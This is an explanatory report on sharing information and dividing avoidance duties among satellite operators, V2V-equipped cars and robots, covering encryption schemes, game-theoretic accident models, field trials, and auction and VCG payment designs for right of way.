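When the US government asked about data sharing, commercial operators said they wanted to limit the exchange of information that could show competitors what their satellites can do, how well they are working and how long they will last, according to *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing* (Dolan, Nayak and Balakrishnan, 2022). For example, a satellite that stops correcting its orbit may be running out of fuel. Military operators have a further reason to limit sharing. Suh and colleagues note that precise orbits could help an enemy aim an anti-satellite weapon.

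Starlink's caution also gives other operators less reason to publish their plans, since they can expect its satellites to move out of the way. SpaceX has agreements with some operators whose satellites cross its orbits. Under these, the crossing satellite is responsible for avoidance well ahead of the encounter, and Starlink can still move nearer the time. Outside these agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 occasions in the latest half-year on which another satellite moved to avoid one of its own. That count isn't directly comparable with Starlink's 207,152 manoeuvres, many of which were for debris or for risks that other operators would ignore. An operator that relies on Starlink to move can free ride on SpaceX's fuel and tracking, but how to divide the work of avoidance is a separate problem from whether operators share their plans.

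Relying on Starlink to avoid a collision is risky, because it can avoid only what it detects in time. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite, whose operator was manoeuvring it without sharing ephemerides. Until five hours before the encounter, the two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart. Then the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's sensors detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. The account comes from the company that sells the constellation and runs the sensors, but it shows that a prediction of a safe pass is unreliable if one operator may change course unannounced.

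### The United Nations as go-between

Some operators would share their data with a government but not with a private company. Altagrove reports that the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) has confirmed this reluctance and has passed messages between operators as a result.

In February 2026 UNOOSA's director, Aarti Holla-Maini, told a conference that her office had been asked for help twice in 14 months. SpaceNews' *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination* recounts both cases. In one, an American operator turned to UNOOSA after a Chinese operator did not answer repeated messages about a conjunction. UNOOSA reached the Chinese operator, which then moved its satellite.

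The other request came from Malaysia, which had a satellite that could not manoeuvre and was heading for a close pass with a North Korean one. UNOOSA gave the distance as 75 metres. Operators typically move a satellite when another object comes within about 5 kilometres. UNOOSA passed the warning to North Korea and asked outside experts to check the data. They advised turning the Malaysian satellite to reduce the chance of a collision. The North Korean satellite moved, but Holla-Maini could not be sure that her office's message was the reason.

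In both cases UNOOSA gave the operators a channel they were willing to use, but not a regular exchange of orbits. UNOOSA could hardly handle many more requests, since its staff has shrunk from 25 to 21. Some of the trouble arises because operators lack each other's contact details. During the same conference, an Italian operator was trying to reach the owner of AeroCube 7, a ten-year-old American satellite that could no longer manoeuvre. The operator's message went through offices in Britain and Washington before it reached an engineer at the conference, who was not the satellite's operator either. There turned out to be no collision risk.

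### A simulation of shared and hidden goals

Dolan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simulation to estimate what operators would gain by sharing their plans. Three satellites and three pieces of debris moved within an area of 2 by 2 kilometres for about an hour. Each satellite was trying to reach a goal position. Halfway through, one satellite received a new goal at a random place within a set distance of the old one.

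The researchers trained the satellites' control software by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They compared a condition in which each satellite told its neighbours its position, velocity and goal with one in which it left out the goal. The comparison isolates the value of knowing neighbours' goals, which tracking cannot reveal. The researchers raised the maximum distance between old and new goals from zero to 1 kilometre in steps of 20 metres, with 100 random starting arrangements at each step.

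Every satellite reached its goal in more of the runs when the satellites shared their goals. The improvement was modest when the new goal lay within 0.3 kilometres of the old one, since the others could roughly guess it. At intermediate distances, sharing more than doubled the success rate. Beyond about 0.65 kilometres, the advantage shrank again. Dolan and colleagues suspect that a large move in an unknown direction is more likely to take a satellite clear of its neighbours, so hiding the new goal does less harm.

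The median number of collisions was the same in both conditions, so the measured gain was in completed missions and shorter journeys. This gain may not carry over to real orbits. Dolan and colleagues call their scenarios "unrealistically dense", with 6 to 13 objects in 4 square kilometres across all their experiments, and advise against reading the collision rates as realistic. The scoring also treated a collision as less serious than a real operator would, since a satellite lost only 5 points, the same number that it earned for being at its goal, and the run continued.

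The satellites were also not self-interested. The software learned from the sum of all their rewards, so a neighbour's success counted as much as a satellite's own. The experiment shows what a group can gain when its members disclose their goals and use the information for the benefit of all. A self-interested satellite might instead learn from a neighbour's goal that the neighbour could easily go around, then hold its own course and leave the neighbour to use the fuel.

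The success rate also doesn't show who benefits from disclosure, because a run counts as a success only if every satellite arrives. The satellite that reveals a new goal might gain from the others making room, or the others might get nearly all the benefit. Operators would need to know which before deciding whether to share. The simulation does suggest that sharing can produce a joint gain for operators to bargain over. Dolan and colleagues leave the design of incentives for sharing to later work.

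Kim and colleagues examined how often two operators need to exchange information. Their simulated satellites updated each other only after both had been in contact with the ground, as many real satellites would. They avoided each other almost as well as satellites that coordinated constantly, with 28.5% fewer exchanges. This suggests that sharing may be less burdensome, but the software again computed one joint plan for both operators, and the study did not test whether rivals would share.

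### A collision probability without the orbits

Operators that fear what their orbits reveal might accept a method that discloses only the risk. Suh and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, designed such a method for two operators and a neutral server. It uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers that it cannot read. Whoever holds the key can then decrypt the result.

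1. *Encrypt.* The server chooses one operator, whose key both will use. Each operator encrypts its satellite's position, velocity, size and margin of error with that key, then encrypts everything again with the server's key. The outer layer stops the operator that holds the inner key from reading its rival's data in transit.
2. *Combine.* The server removes the outer layer and calculates the satellites' relative position and velocity. It cannot read these, because the inner layer remains.
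3. *Sample.* The server draws many random errors and scales them by the encrypted margins. This produces a large set of possible encounters, still encrypted.
4. *Compare.* For each possible encounter, the server has to find out whether the satellites come close enough to touch. It disguises the two numbers to be compared and asks the operator with the key which is larger.
5. *Count.* The fraction of simulated encounters that end in a collision is the estimated collision probability.

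In the fourth step, the server disguises the numbers with simple arithmetic. Suppose the satellites would be 300 metres apart, and would touch if they were 10 metres apart. The server needs to compare the squares of these distances, 90,000 and 100. It multiplies both squares by a secret number, say 7, and adds another, say 3. The operator decrypts the results, 630,003 and 703, and reports that the first is larger, without learning either distance. The server uses a similar trick for square roots and division, which it cannot compute directly on encrypted numbers.

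The method may need a lot of computation when risks are small. The server would need 100,000 samples to expect ten collisions at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 33 million at Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million. Suh and colleagues leave a speed comparison with earlier methods to future work. They also concede that operators may not find a politically neutral server that they all trust.

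A more basic limit is that the design does not check whether the orbits operators enter are true. It assumes *semi-honest* participants, who may try to learn each other's secrets but follow the procedure correctly. If an operator enters a position 5 kilometres from the real one, the server calculates the collision probability for the wrong orbit, and the other operator sees only a reassuringly low number. The server cannot compare the entry with radar observations because it cannot read the entry.

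The method could even give operators a new reason to lie. A dishonest operator might enter a series of invented orbits, note which ones raised the collision probability, and gradually locate a satellite that its rival wanted to hide. Limiting the number of requests would make this harder. The method works well for two operators that want to avoid a collision and whose only concern about each other is secrecy, since neither would gain from a false entry.

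### Warnings in return for ephemerides

CelesTrak's *Keynote Address* traces data sharing among operators to the Space Data Association, which they founded in 2009 to screen one another's ephemerides instead of relying on government agencies. The US Department of Defense was at first reluctant to use the operators' data and preferred its own tracking, which left out planned manoeuvres.

SpaceX now offers tracking data in exchange for ephemerides. Its Stargaze system detects about 30 million passing objects a day with nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras that Starlink satellites carry to find their orientation. In early 2026 the company announced that operators who submit ephemerides would receive free collision warnings based on these sightings. More than a dozen operators had already taken part in a closed trial. SatNews (2026) reports that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators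 on 25 August 2026 and requires them to submit their positions and planned manoeuvres. The platform checks each uploaded path against the others and the Stargaze catalogue, and sends any warnings within a minute.

Unlike appeals to good citizenship, this changes operators' incentives. An operator that shares gets an immediate benefit, which SpaceX can withhold from those that don't. The offer is worth most to small companies without their own tracking, and less to a military operator that has its own radars and wants to keep its orbits secret. Operators can still free ride to some extent, because SpaceX publishes Starlink's ephemerides to everyone and its satellites also avoid the spacecraft of operators that don't share. By October 2026, about half of the active satellites that Starlink had avoided that year still belonged to such operators, though the service had been open for less than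 two months.

The arrangement is free, but operators also hand their planned movements to SpaceX, a very large competitor. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model* compares it to a social media platform whose users give up their data in exchange for access. SpaceX expects to operate up to 100,000 Starlink satellites and up to a million more for AI computing.

In return, the platform analyses how accurate each operator's predictions are, which the encrypted method cannot do. This helps to expose impossible orbits and understated errors. SpaceX presents the analysis as a service to operators and has not announced that it will exclude those whose data are poor. The check also works only in hindsight. Nicolls estimates that Stargaze tracks about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, but no measurement can reveal an operator's future manoeuvres,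 as a panellist who called for more incentives to share ephemerides pointed out in ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*.

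## Hazard warnings between cars that can raise the accident rate

Warnings between cars can lead to accidents even if every warning is true and arrives in time, by changing how people drive when they see no warning. This differs from the problem for drones and satellites, which are at risk when information about another craft's path is missing or wrong.

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V, lets a car that detects a crash or other hazard alert nearby cars automatically. According to Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, the Volkswagen Group already builds such warnings into its production cars. Because cars send the warnings automatically, dishonest warnings are less of a concern than how drivers respond to them. Drivers have separate destinations and each weighs lost time against the risk of a crash, and only some drivers have V2V equipment.

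*On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022) models this situation as a game and finds that warning only the equipped drivers can make accidents more frequent than warning nobody. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, June 2026) corrects the model's central equation and examines what happens as more drivers acquire V2V.

### Careful and reckless drivers

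The model has a single road and so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the accident rate. Each driver chooses to be careful or reckless, where "reckless" covers any faster and riskier style, such as following closely or changing lanes often.

| | Accident ahead | Clear road |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful driver** | 0 | 1 |
| **Reckless driver** | *r* | 0 |

A careful driver avoids an existing accident but loses time if the road is clear. A reckless driver saves that time but runs into any accident, at an expected cost of *r* > 1. The drivers are self-interested, so their costs exclude the danger they create for others.

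Four more quantities complete the model:

- *Adoption*, *y*, is the fraction of drivers who have V2V.
- *Detection*, *q*(*y*), is the probability that the system detects an accident that has happened. It never falls as adoption rises.
- The *signalling probability*, *β*, is the chance that the system shows a detected accident to equipped drivers. Whoever designs the system chooses it.
- The *risk function*, *p*(*z*), is the probability of an accident when a fraction *z* of drivers are reckless. It never falls as *z* rises.

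A warning appears only after an accident, so it cannot prevent that accident. The model is easiest to follow as a sequence in which how people drive now determines the chance that the next drivers will come across an accident.

### The two thresholds for caution

Let *P* be the overall probability of an accident. A driver without V2V expects a cost of 1 − *P* from driving carefully and *rP* from driving recklessly. These are equal when

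*P* = 1/(1 + *r*).

Above this ordinary threshold, drivers without V2V are careful. Below it, they are reckless.

An equipped driver who sees a warning is always careful, because Liu and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms. An equipped driver who sees no warning has a subtler choice. The system would have shown some accidents, so its silence is mildly good news. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an accident given no warning is

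*P*(1 − *βq*)/(1 − *βqP*),

which is lower than *P* whenever the system shows any warnings at all. Setting this equal to 1/(1 + *r*) gives the threshold for unwarned equipped drivers:

*P* = 1/(1 + *r*(1 − *βq*)).

This silence threshold is the higher of the two. When the accident probability is between them, a driver without V2V is careful, but an equipped driver who sees no warning is reckless. The gap between the thresholds widens as the system gets better at showing accidents.

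### The corrected accident probability

Let *d*ᵤ be the fraction of all drivers who are reckless when no warning is showing, and *d*ₛ the fraction who are reckless when one is. A warning is showing with probability *βqP*. Liu and colleagues therefore write

*P* = (1 − *βqP*) × *p*(*d*ᵤ) + *βqP* × *p*(*d*ₛ).

*P* appears on both sides because accidents trigger warnings, warnings change driving, and driving changes the accident rate. Solving for *P* gives

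*P* = *p*(*d*ᵤ) / (1 + *βq*[*p*(*d*ᵤ) − *p*(*d*ₛ)]).

The 2022 model averaged *D*, the fraction of drivers who are reckless at a given moment, and then applied the risk function *p* to that average, which gives *p*(E[*D*]), where E stands for an average. The new model applies *p* first and then averages the results, which gives E[*p*(*D*)].

Suppose everyone is reckless half the time, when the accident risk is 25%, and nobody is reckless the other half, when the risk is 5%. The true average risk is 15%. The old method would use the risk for a road on which half the drivers are always reckless, which is 19.1% with the risk function in the next example, although the road is never in that state.

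The two methods give the same results when the risk function is a straight line. Several of Gould and Brown's examples use straight-line risk functions, so the correction does not change the accident probabilities there.

### A worked example

Liu and colleagues give an example with *r* = 3.35, *p*(*z*) = 0.05 + 0.20√*z* and *q*(*y*) = 0.9√*y*. The accident risk is 5% if everyone is careful and 25% if everyone is reckless, and the system detects 90% of accidents at full adoption. These values illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real road.

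The ordinary threshold is 1/4.35, or 22.99%, and without warnings the accident probability settles there. If everyone were reckless, the probability would be 25%, and some drivers would find caution worthwhile. If too many were careful, it would fall below 22.99%, and some would speed up. In equilibrium, about 81% of drivers are reckless.

Now suppose that half the drivers have V2V and the system shows them 35% of the accidents it detects. All the equipped drivers are reckless when they see no warning. About a third of the drivers without V2V stay careful, which offsets this recklessness and keeps the accident probability at 22.99%. More of the drivers without V2V would be careful if that probability rose, and fewer if it fell.

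At full adoption, no other drivers are left to offset the recklessness of those who see no warning. The silence threshold is now 30.35%. A driver who sees no warning puts the chance of an accident at 17.4%, below the 22.99% at which caution is worthwhile, so every unwarned driver is reckless. Drivers see no warning 92.6% of the time, when the accident risk is 25%, and a warning 7.4% of the time, when the risk is 5%. The average risk is 23.52%, higher than if cars never sent warnings.

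The accident rate begins to rise at about 93.5% adoption when the system shows 35% of detected accidents, and at about 84% when it shows 10%. By then, all drivers without V2V are careful. Each one who acquires it becomes reckless whenever no warning is showing, which is most of the time.

The result also depends on how many of the detected accidents the system shows:

| Detected accidents shown | Accident probability at half adoption | Accident probability at full adoption |
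|---|---|---|
| None | 22.99% | 22.99% |
| 10% | 22.99% | 24.56% |
| 35% | 22.99% | 23.52% |
| All | 22.99% | 21.19% |

At full adoption, showing a warning for every detected accident reduces accidents overall. Warnings then appear 19% of the time, often enough that the careful driving they prompt prevents more accidents than the extra recklessness causes.

Without the correction, the calculated accident probability at full adoption would have been 24.2% with 35% of accidents signalled and 22.8% with all of them signalled. The old equation therefore overstated the harm from partial signalling and missed most of the benefit from full signalling.

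Drivers would want V2V even where it makes the road more dangerous. At full adoption, when the system shows drivers 35% of accidents, an equipped driver's expected cost is 0.54. A driver who gave up the equipment would do best to drive carefully, and would have an expected cost of 0.76. An equipped driver can always ignore the warnings, so having them never leaves that driver worse off at a given accident rate. The extra accidents result from everyone's adoption, and no driver takes that effect into account when buying a car.

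### Why the best policy is to show all warnings or none

Liu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that, for some values of the model's quantities and some fixed signalling probability, the accident probability rises over a range of adoption levels. The example above proves this. The rise in that example is only about half a percentage point, but they note that it can be larger with other values.

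According to the second theorem, if a designer chooses the best signalling probability at each level of adoption, higher adoption never raises the accident probability but may leave it unchanged.

The best choice is always to signal every detected accident or none, a result that Gould and Brown had already reached with the old equation. As the signalling probability rises, the absence of a warning at first becomes more reassuring and more unwarned drivers become reckless, so the accident probability stays level or rises. Once all the unwarned equipped drivers are reckless, further warnings only increase the time when equipped drivers are careful, so the accident probability stays level or falls. The accident probability is therefore lowest when the signalling probability is at its minimum or maximum.

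In the example at full adoption, the accident rate peaks at 24.6%, when the system shows about 9% of detected accidents. The system must show nearly half of them to bring the rate back down to 22.99%, its level without V2V.

As adoption grows, the best policy can switch at most once from showing no warnings to showing all of them. In the example, it switches at about 79% adoption. Below that level the two policies give the same accident probability, so a designer could show every warning from the start without raising it. On other roads, showing every warning is worse than showing none.

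### When warnings can help at all

For warnings to reduce accidents, they have to bring the accident probability below the level at which it would settle without them. The most favourable case has full adoption and perfect detection, with every accident shown. Comparing this case with the ordinary threshold gives a necessary condition:

*r* < (1 − *p*(0))/*p*(1).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and *r* is 3.35, so warnings can help. Detection reaches only 90% in this case, which lowers the actual limit to 3.72.

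Warnings fail when accidents are too costly because costly accidents already make people careful, and the absence of a warning reassures them and removes some of that caution. If *r* is 3 or less in the example, everyone is reckless without warnings, so there is no caution to lose and any warning the system shows is an improvement. If *r* is between 3 and 3.72, whether warnings help depends on adoption and detection.

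*Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, an extended version of Gould and Brown's paper, includes a case well beyond the limit, in which *r* is 20, the risk runs from 10% to 90%, and 90% of drivers have V2V. Without warnings, fear of a crash keeps every driver careful, and the accident probability is 10%. If the system shows all its warnings, enough unwarned drivers become reckless to raise the probability to 13.98%.

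The condition could be hard to meet on real roads. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver would encounter an accident on one trip in a thousand if everyone were reckless, and almost never if everyone were careful. Warnings could then help only if a crash were less than about 1,000 times as bad as needless caution. If needless caution delays a driver by a minute, a crash would have to be less bad than losing 17 hours, and a serious crash is far worse than that. Either most warning systems do harm, which would be surprising, or real drivers respond less strongly to the absence of a warning than the model assumes.

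### False alarms and total cost

The 2026 model has no false alarms, but Gould and Brown's extended version does. The system broadcasts a warning with probability *t*(*y*) if an accident has happened and with the lower probability *f*(*y*) if none has. A warning is no longer proof of an accident, so some warned drivers may be reckless too. The order in which drivers become reckless stays the same, with unwarned drivers with V2V first, drivers without V2V next and warned drivers last.

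The paradox can occur without false alarms. In an example from Gould and Brown with no false alarms, 90% of drivers have V2V, the system detects 81% of accidents, *r* is 3 and the risk runs from 10% to 40%. The accident probability is 25% if the system shows no warnings, about 33% if it shows 40% of the accidents it detects, and about 30% if it shows them all, so the safest policy is to show none.

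In the extended paper, the policy with the fewest accidents can have a higher social cost, which is the expected cost summed over all drivers. In one case, showing every warning raises the accident probability from 16.7% to 39.7% but lowers the average cost per driver from 0.83 to 0.60.

That fall is not a good argument for accepting more accidents. The cost table gives caution a cost of 1 on a clear road and 0 when there is an accident, so a higher accident rate lowers the average cost of caution. The table also counts only what happens to drivers who come upon a crash, not the harm to the people already in it. Including that harm might well reverse the result.

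### How much depends on the assumptions

Few people apply Bayes' rule while driving. *Rationality and Behavior Feedback in a Model of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2023) also tests simpler drivers, who either trust the warning system completely, ignore it and always drive carefully, or ignore it and always drive recklessly. The accident probability is exactly the same as with drivers who apply Bayes' rule.

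This makes the result only somewhat more credible, because the simpler drivers still choose the strategy with the lowest expected cost, which requires a good idea of how often accidents happen and how often the system misses them. Someone with a new car would need time to learn this, and might trust the system too much or too little. The equivalence proof also uses the old equation.

When Gould and Brown held the accident probability fixed, instead of letting it depend on how people drive, better information never raised the social cost. Models that treat hazards as given, as most earlier research did, therefore cannot reproduce this paradox.

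Both the choice of *β* and the second theorem assume that a single body controls what every equipped car shows. That body would also need to know the adoption level, the cost of accidents and the risk function well enough to tell which policy is better. In practice, rival carmakers set their own alert rules. The signalling probability may also be low unintentionally, because a carmaker suppresses uncertain alerts to avoid annoying its customers or because two brands' systems are incompatible. Any of these could leave a road in the middle range, where the model predicts the most accidents.

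Even a single designer would find it hard to withhold all warnings. The system would have information about a crash around the next bend and still let an equipped driver run into it, because keeping drivers uncertain prevents more crashes on average. Gould and Brown leave to later work the question of how drivers would respond to a system they know may withhold information.

Drivers in the model cannot take another route, and a warning is either on or off. Real messages can carry more information. *Know What, Know Why* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for roadside cameras that also explain why a warning has been issued, which reduced unnecessary braking in simulations. Better explanations could help drivers respond more sensibly to warnings, but they do not change what a driver infers when there is no message.

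*Honest reports.* Liu and colleagues also leave out vehicles that send false hazard reports on purpose, which need their own deterrents.

### Evidence from real roads

None of the V2V models uses data from real traffic. The closest evidence that true information can cause crashes comes from pedestrian countdown signals, which display the seconds left before a traffic light changes and are also visible to drivers.

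Kapoor and Magesan (2012), in *Paging Inspector Sands*, studied Toronto, which installed pedestrian countdown signals gradually across the city. The order of installation depended on cost, not on the intersections' crash records, so they could compare intersections with and without countdowns in the same month. They estimated that countdowns raised collisions by about 5% at the average intersection, or about 21.5 more a month across the city. Cars hit fewer pedestrians but hit each other more often, largely because more drivers tailgated.

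The likely mechanism resembles the one in the V2V models. Drivers who learn that more time remains than they expected become more aggressive, and those who learn that less remains become more cautious. In Kapoor and Magesan's account, the first effect is larger. A countdown with plenty of time left works much like a warning light that stays off. But every driver can see the countdown, so the Toronto results provide little evidence about partial adoption.

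Kapoor and Magesan conclude that cities should give this information to pedestrians and hide it from drivers. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, suggests a spoken countdown that only pedestrians could hear. It also quotes the published version of the study, which concludes that countdowns can improve safety in historically dangerous cities but may reduce it in historically safe ones. This would fit the idea that reassurance does the most harm where people are already careful, although a city can be dangerous for many reasons besides carelessness.

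Trials of in-car warnings have had more encouraging results. Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Evaluation* (2022) covers 355 Australian volunteers who drove their own cars for nine months with a warning display. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to have the warnings on for either the first or the last six months, and a small control group never saw any.

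With the warnings on, drivers approached roadworks, red lights and crossing pedestrians 1% to 2% more slowly. They also ran 22% fewer red lights. The warnings about hazards such as crashes or water on the road are the closest to those in the models, but they appeared only 504 times, too few to draw a conclusion.

No crashes occurred near the events during the trial, so the department estimated the effect on crashes from the changes in speed. Its highest estimate, a 13% to 20% reduction in fatal and serious injury crashes, assumes that every vehicle has the system. The estimate also includes a speed display evaluated in another study and two warnings tested only in a driving simulator.

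The Ipswich trial could not have detected the harm that the models predict, because the researchers analysed driving only from about 30 seconds before a warning was due until 30 seconds after the driver passed the hazard. In the models, the extra risk arises on the rest of the journey, when no warning appears. The analysis would have missed any volunteers who drove faster on quiet roads because they trusted the display to alert them.

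Crash counts would capture both effects, but they are scarce. Balke, Simek and Rafferty (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, brought together the results of three American pilots:

| Pilot | Reported change in crashes |
|---|---|
| **New York City** | Rear-end and sideswipe crashes that caused only damage fell by 9.4% and 15.0%. Those that caused injuries fell by 5.3% and 1.5%, too little to rule out chance. |
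| **Tampa** | There was not enough evidence to report any reduction. |
| **Wyoming** | The overall crash rate on the corridor fell from 0.860 to 0.700, but crashes that killed or seriously injured people rose slightly. |

New York's figures are the best field evidence that warnings reduce crashes, but they are hard to interpret because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted all three pilots and few of the vehicles on the road had the equipment. Adoption was also too low to test the prediction of Liu and colleagues. In their example, warnings do no harm at any signalling probability until adoption passes about 81%. All three sites had serious trouble with false alerts early on, so the assumption of no false alarms did not hold even in supervised trials.

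Other field tests measure how many drivers a warning reaches. U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Continuous App-Based Traffic Alerts Reduced Uninformed Drivers by 79.45 Percent* (2026) summarises one on a Slovenian motorway. Reaching more drivers is necessary for warnings to work, but in the models it also makes the absence of a warning more reassuring. A convincing test would record how the same people drive on clear roads before and after they get used to the warnings, and would count all their crashes.

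### Cars that do not speed up in silence

An automated car need not react to the absence of a warning as a person would. In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal designed a rule that slows a car when another source reports a hazard ahead and otherwise leaves its driving unchanged. Emergency braking still depends on the car's own sensors. If the source misses a hazard, the car is therefore no worse off than it would be without the reports, and a false alarm only delays it.

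In the simulation, a car approached a stationary obstacle on a motorway, with ten runs for each setting. Without a report, the car was travelling at 86.5 kilometres an hour when its sensors detected the obstacle, 3.1 seconds before a collision. With an accurate report, it had slowed to 59.6 kilometres an hour by then, which left 4.5 seconds. When the obstacle was 50 metres closer than reported, the car still had 3.7 seconds. Most of this gain comes from the lower speed. The simulation had no other traffic, so it didn't test whether a car behind might run into one that slowed for a false alarm.

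In the worked example, the rule would remove the harm. Suppose that everyone has V2V and that 81% of cars are reckless when no warning is showing, the same share as without the system. If all of them slow down for a warning, the accident probability is 21.8% when 35% of detected accidents are shown and 19.8% when all are shown. When the unwarned drivers adapt, the probabilities are 23.5% and 21.2%, respectively.

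Self-interested operators would have a reason to break this rule. When every detected accident triggers a warning, a car that receives no warning has a 2.4% chance of meeting an accident, far below the 22.99% at which caution becomes worthwhile. A delivery firm whose cars sped up when they received no warning would gain time on its rivals, while other road users would bear most of the added risk. A regulator could check for this more easily than with human drivers, by running a car's software on the same clear road with the warning system on and off and comparing its speeds.

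## Deciding who gives way when each agent's costs are private

Two agents that share their paths honestly and give true warnings can learn that they are about to collide, but not which of them should move. Over Dallas, the firm that filed its plan later has to replan, and in orbit Starlink often moves because nobody else will. Neither practice accounts for how much a detour would set back each side. Robot A may be carrying ice cream to an impatient customer while robot B is going home empty. Only the firm that runs a robot knows how urgent its trip is, and each firm has a reason to say that its robot is in a hurry.

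*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) proposes an auction for the right of way, in which robots bid for credits. The more credits a robot wins, the less it has to swerve. Physics determines how much the robots must swerve in total, and the auction only divides that amount among them. Lying about costs can therefore make avoiding a collision more costly, but it doesn't make it less safe.

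### How much correction safety requires

Each robot has a *preferred control*, the steering it would choose if it had the place to itself. A *safety function*, *h*, shows whether the robots' joint state is acceptable. It is zero or positive when they are safe and negative when they are not. For two robots at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂ that must stay at least a distance *d* apart,

*h* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂|² − *d*² ≥ 0.

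This condition concerns positions, which robots cannot change instantly. By the time *h* reaches zero, it may be too late to turn. The robots therefore also need a condition on how they steer now. In the experiment by Corbin and colleagues, the condition for each pair is

*h*″ + 2.4*h*′ + 1.44*h* ≥ 0,

where *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes and *h*″ is the rate at which *h*′ changes. The closer the robots are and the faster they approach each other, the larger *h*″ has to be, and they can raise it by turning away. If they start far enough apart for their speed and always meet this condition, *h* never becomes negative.

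For any number of robots, the condition takes the form *Au* ≥ *b*. Here *u* lists the robots' steering commands, *A* gives the effect of each command on safety, and *b* is the smallest total effect that will do. If the preferred controls *û* already satisfy the condition, nobody has to change course. If not, the shortfall is the *safety deficit*,

*S* = *b* − *Aû*,

and the robots' corrections have to add up to at least *S*.

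### Bidding to stay on course

The credits of all the robots involved add up to 1. The procedure has six steps:

1. *Detect.* The system calculates the deficit from the robots' positions, headings and preferred controls, and identifies the robots involved.
2. *Bid.* Each of these robots names a price per unit of credit and the most credit it wants.
3. *Allocate.* The auctioneer fills the highest-priced requests first, until no credit remains, and works out what each robot owes.
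4. *Revise.* The robots take turns changing their bids until they reach an equilibrium.
5. *Convert.* With *n* robots involved, a robot with credit *c* has to supply a correction of *S*(1 − *c*)/(*n* − 1).
6. *Steer.* Each robot makes the smallest change to its steering that supplies its correction.

The robots keep their credits until a new deficit arises or the group involved changes. The deficit varies from moment to moment, so a robot bids for relief without knowing how large the total burden is.

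With two robots, the one that wins 70% of the credit does 30% of the correction. In larger groups, the formula caps each robot's share of the correction, at half in a group of three and a quarter in a group of five, even if one robot could move far more easily than the rest.

A robot reveals its movements, its preferred control and its bids. It keeps its full valuation (how much each possible amount of credit would be worth to it) private, although each revised bid reveals another point of that valuation.

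The corrections add up to *S* whatever the robots bid, so safety does not depend on honest bidding. It does depend on every robot making its share of the correction and being able to turn sharply enough to do so. Corbin and colleagues leave steering limits to later work, and their proposal has no penalty for a robot that wins little credit and still holds its course.

### Four robots on a test floor

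The experiment used four real robots that drove at 10 centimetres a second, could only steer, and had to stay 12 centimetres apart. Robot 1 met the other three one after another. The researchers compared the auction with a standard controller that makes the smallest overall change to the robots' steering and ignores earlier encounters.

All four robots started with the same valuation, but the researchers programmed each robot's valuation to rise eightfold after every encounter. Robot 1 therefore won 50% of the credit in its first encounter, 71% in its second and 92% in its third.

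| | Corrective turning, standard controller (radians) | Corrective turning, auction (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 5.201 | 3.395 |
| **Robot 2** | 1.610 | 1.664 |
| **Robot 3** | 1.713 | 2.147 |
| **Robot 4** | 2.178 | 3.458 |
| **Total** | 10.702 | 10.664 |

The robots kept their distance under both controllers. The auction cut robot 1's turning by 35% but left the robots' total turning almost unchanged. Robot 4 turned slightly more than robot 1 because it met robot 1 last, when robot 1 was bidding most aggressively.

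The shift towards the other robots follows from the eightfold rule. Under the experiment's valuation formula, each extra encounter should widen the gap in credit by (ln 8)/5, or about 0.42, and it did. The experiment is good evidence that the auction and the steering work together on real machines. But it covers only one scenario, no robot bid dishonestly, and the results omit the robots' payments.

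### When one detour costs three times the other

Suppose robots A and B are about to collide and can split the course correction between them. Each robot's cost grows with the square of its share, so sharp swerves cost disproportionately more than gentle ones. Making the whole correction would cost A's firm 48 cents and B's firm 16 cents.

| Split of the correction | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
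|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **B does everything** | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **A does a quarter, B three quarters** | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The last split has the lowest total cost, because at that point a little more correction would add the same amount to each robot's cost. In the auction, this split corresponds to a credit of 0.75 for robot A and 0.25 for robot B.

Suppose that the robots state their costs and a computer picks the cheapest split, with no payments. If robot B claims that its costs are as high as robot A's, the computer divides the correction equally. Robot B's cost falls from 9 cents to 4, while robot A's rises from 3 to 12. Robot A has the same reason to exaggerate, and once both do, the stated costs reveal very little about the real ones.

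Overbidding is hard to prevent without money. Das, Nath and Saha (2019) explain in *SPARCAS* that without a way to penalise overbidding, the only rules that always make honesty the best choice are degenerate ones, such as always giving one preselected robot its way.

### Charging each robot for the loss it causes

*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments*, or VCG payments, remove the gain from exaggeration. The organiser chooses the outcome with the lowest total stated cost and then charges each agent the loss that it imposes on the others:

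payment = others' cost with the agent present − others' cost without it.

Without robot A, robot B would not have to swerve, so robot A pays robot B's 9 cents. Robot B likewise pays robot A's 3 cents. Each robot's own cost plus its payment is 12 cents, the total cost of both detours. A robot can therefore lower this sum only by lowering the total cost, and an honest report does that best. If robot B exaggerates as before, its own cost falls to 4 cents but its payment rises to 12, so it loses 4 cents overall.

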